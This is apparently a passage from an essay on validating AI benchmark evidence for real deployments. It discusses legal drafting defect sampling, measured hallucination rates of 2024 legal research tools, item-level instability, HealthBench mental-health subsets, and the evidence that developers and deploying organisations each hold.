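One defect in 200 files gives an upper limit of 2.35%, and two give 3.11%, so a second defect changes the verdict. At this sample size, a use with a true defect rate of 1%, well within the allowed limit, would pass only about 40% of the time. The firm should therefore expect many unresolved results or test more files.

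Using a single catch rate for both types of clause is also risky. In the hypothetical case, with a normal search and assuming that review adds no new defects, the lawyers corrected 37 of the 38 defective termination memos but only 34 of the 52 defective notice memos, or 79% overall. Applying that overall rate to each type would predict 8 remaining defects for termination and 11 for notice, but the counts in the case are 1 and 18.

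The firm still doesn't know whether the benchmark predicts defects in its drafts. It tested only one system, whose benchmark score is the same for all 400 requests, so the score can't explain why some drafts are worse than others. To find out, the firm would need to test several systems on the same requests and compare their defect rates with their benchmark scores. The firm is now using the local study instead of the benchmark to make its decision, though the benchmark may still help it choose systems to try.

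Even with the supported result, the firm still has to weigh the lawyers' time and its duty to clients before it decides. It could, for example, let the system only suggest searches. The firm also had to choose the 3% limit itself, because the benchmark couldn't provide it.

### What legal-research tools did in 2024

Real products have shown a similar gap. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Thomson Reuters said it avoided hallucinations by relying on trusted content. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three of the companies' tools on 202 preregistered questions between March and May 2024. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support its claim.

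Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on more than 17% of the questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about a third. Lexis+ AI linked to real documents, but in one answer it presented a rule as good law while citing the decision that had overturned it. The companies had inferred that the answers were reliable because the systems searched real sources, but they had published no evidence for that inference.

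These rates don't fill the gap in the hypothetical case. They describe tools from 2024, the researchers wrote or selected the questions to probe particular weaknesses, and no lawyer corrected the answers. Reynolds uses them only as a reason for the firm to record such errors.

Reynolds goes too far, though, in treating another result from Magesh and colleagues as evidence of omitted authorities. They found that more than 60% of Ask Practical Law AI's answers were "incomplete", meaning that the tool refused, gave an irrelevant answer or cited no source for its key claims. A lawyer can usually see those problems at once, unlike a controlling case missing from an otherwise well-cited memo. The researchers also counted partly correct answers as correct, so some answers with omissions may have passed as accurate. Reynolds's own audit should catch this mismatch between incomplete answers and omitted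 authorities.

### What a stable average can hide

A developer can also break the chain by publishing too little. Suppose a benchmark runs the same N questions before and after a change, such as adding irrelevant text, and δᵢ is the change in the score on question i. The net change and the item instability are

L = (1/N) Σδᵢ and INS = (1/N) Σ|δᵢ|.

Reynolds constructs three cases with 100 questions each, all with L = 0. In case A, no score changes. In case B, 50 scores rise by 0.20 and 50 fall by 0.20, so INS is 0.20. In case C, no score changes either, but ten questions have an expected loss of 0.80 before and after. A buyer who sees only the average change can't tell the three cases apart, and one who also sees INS still can't tell A from C. But C may be by far the worst for someone who has to decide whether the failures are tolerable.

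He then checks by simulation whether item-level data would reveal the problem. Because he sets the true values, he can compare the estimates with them. In a version of case C, the true change among the worst-changing tenth of questions is zero, and the estimate is 0.0013. The true expected loss on the riskiest tenth is 0.80, and the estimate is 0.791. He uses half the trials to select the worst questions and the other half to measure them, so that questions that were merely unlucky don't distort the estimates. The simulation shows that the two quantities can differ widely and that item-level data can recover both, but it doesn't show how often real benchmarks have this problem.

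Real data provide some evidence of case B. *The Illusion of Robustness*, a 2026 study that Reynolds cites, added irrelevant text to benchmark questions in 32 comparisons of models and benchmarks. The median net change was about 0.7 percentage points in either direction, while the median item instability was 6.8 points. Random variation between runs also raises instability, so one should compare such a figure with the instability found by rerunning the original questions.

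### Mental health in HealthBench

HealthBench is OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations. Doctors wrote its scoring criteria, but the benchmark has no labels for medical specialties, so a buyer can't look up a score for mental health, for example.

*Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) identifies 332 conversations about mental health and compares each system's score on them with its overall score. The differences ranged from −0.034 to +0.047 across systems. These differences are small and partly noise, since even with all 332 conversations, the margin of error for a mental-health score would probably be almost ±0.03.

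The mix of topics is a bigger problem. Postpartum depression makes up 26.8% of the mental-health conversations (about 89), suicidal crisis 4.5%, eating disorders 1.5% and psychosis 0.9% (about three). If a system's average score on suicidal crises fell by a disastrous 0.5, its mental-health score would fall by only about 0.02 and its overall HealthBench score by less than 0.002. A small difference between the two averages should therefore give a crisis service little reassurance.

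It is also uncertain which conversations count as mental health. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found 610, nearly twice as many, by having a language model screen the conversations and three clinicians review the candidates. The smaller set had matched human reviewers' judgements 99% of the time, so the teams seem to have defined the category differently. "Mental health" is only a label, in the terms of Reynolds's audit, and two studies that use it may have different populations.

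Flathers and colleagues report that scores on their set closely track the published HealthBench scores of several models. For example, GPT-4.1 scored 0.483 on their set with the same automatic judge, and its published score is 0.48. Kimi K3 scored 0.568, lower than its predecessor, Kimi K2.6, which scored 0.627. They conclude that the quality of mental-health conversations doesn't automatically improve as models advance. The comparison doesn't show that the decline is specific to mental health, because they didn't run the newer models on the rest of HealthBench.

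Developers could check this without running their models again if they kept a score for each conversation, not only the average. Flathers and colleagues published the identifiers of their 610 conversations, so developers can pick out the scores for those conversations and calculate a mental-health score from them.

### Does this add anything to Kane?

One could object that Kane's framework already covers all this, because an argument with a gap between two studies is incomplete. *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) describes validation as judging both whether the whole argument is coherent and complete and whether its inferences and assumptions are plausible.

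Reynolds concedes that his principle doesn't fill a hole in Kane's theory. He replies that the weakest-link rule depends on there being a chain, and with AI there often isn't one. A school usually gives, marks and interprets one assessment of the same students. An AI developer, a software company and a hospital may each study a different system, and someone else may combine their results later. This seems a fair defence of the audit as a practical tool. It is unknown whether the audit leads to better decisions, and Reynolds calls for studies that compare evaluators who use it with those who don't.

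Two older methods deal with parts of the same problem. Generalizability theory measures how much scores vary with each feature of a test, such as its questions or its markers. In the simplest case, with n questions per system, the reliability of the comparison between systems is

σₛ² / (σₛ² + σₑ²/n),

where σₛ² is the variance between systems and σₑ² the remaining variance from question to question. If these are 9 and 900, 100 questions give a reliability of 0.5 and 900 questions give 0.9. But if every system ran in one harness, the data contain no estimate of how much the harness matters, and more questions can't supply it. The theory works within a single design, while Reynolds's audit asks whether two separate designs cover the same ground. A larger study that varies the harness could connect them.

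Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed causal transportability, a theory of when researchers can use an effect measured in one place to predict the effect in another. Researchers draw a diagram of the causes and mark those that may differ between the places. They then work out mathematically whether the available data determine the effect in the new place.

Suppose a new prompt reduces wrong answers by 10 percentage points on incomplete messages and by 2 on complete ones. If 10% of test messages are incomplete, the average reduction on the test is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 points. If half the hospital's messages are incomplete, the expected reduction there is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 points, provided the prompt has the same effect on each kind of message in both settings. Reynolds recommends this stricter method for causal claims. His audit also covers non-causal claims, such as whether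 a benchmark score predicts defects, but it has no theorem showing when such a prediction is justified.

### Evidence that only one side has

No single organisation can usually check the whole chain, because each holds evidence that the others lack.

| Developer | Hospital or law firm |
| --- | --- |
| The exact model version and how it relates to earlier ones | Which requests arrive, and how often |
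| Test questions, prompts, tools and scoring decisions | The right answers for its own cases |
| Results for each question and for repeated runs | What its reviewers catch, and how long they take |
| Known failures, and which updates invalidate a result | Which errors reach patients or clients |

Independent evaluators can run both the benchmark and the later study, but they can't infer an undisclosed training history from a product name or a hospital's routines from its website. Developers don't have to publish everything, since a trusted auditor could inspect confidential results, but somebody must see those results in enough detail to check how they relate to the later study. A claim about an outcome nobody can observe, such as harm to patients who never write back, can't yet be tested.

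The developer also needs to warn the hospital of changes to the model, and the hospital needs to tell the developer about failures that the developer's tests missed. After an update, the hospital can keep its sampling rules, reference answers and definition of an unwarned error, but it has to measure the new version's replies again. If the developer changes the model without notice and won't let the hospital keep a fixed version, the hospital can't tell whether its evidence still applies. Reynolds would then allow only a narrower or conditional use, and in some cases none.
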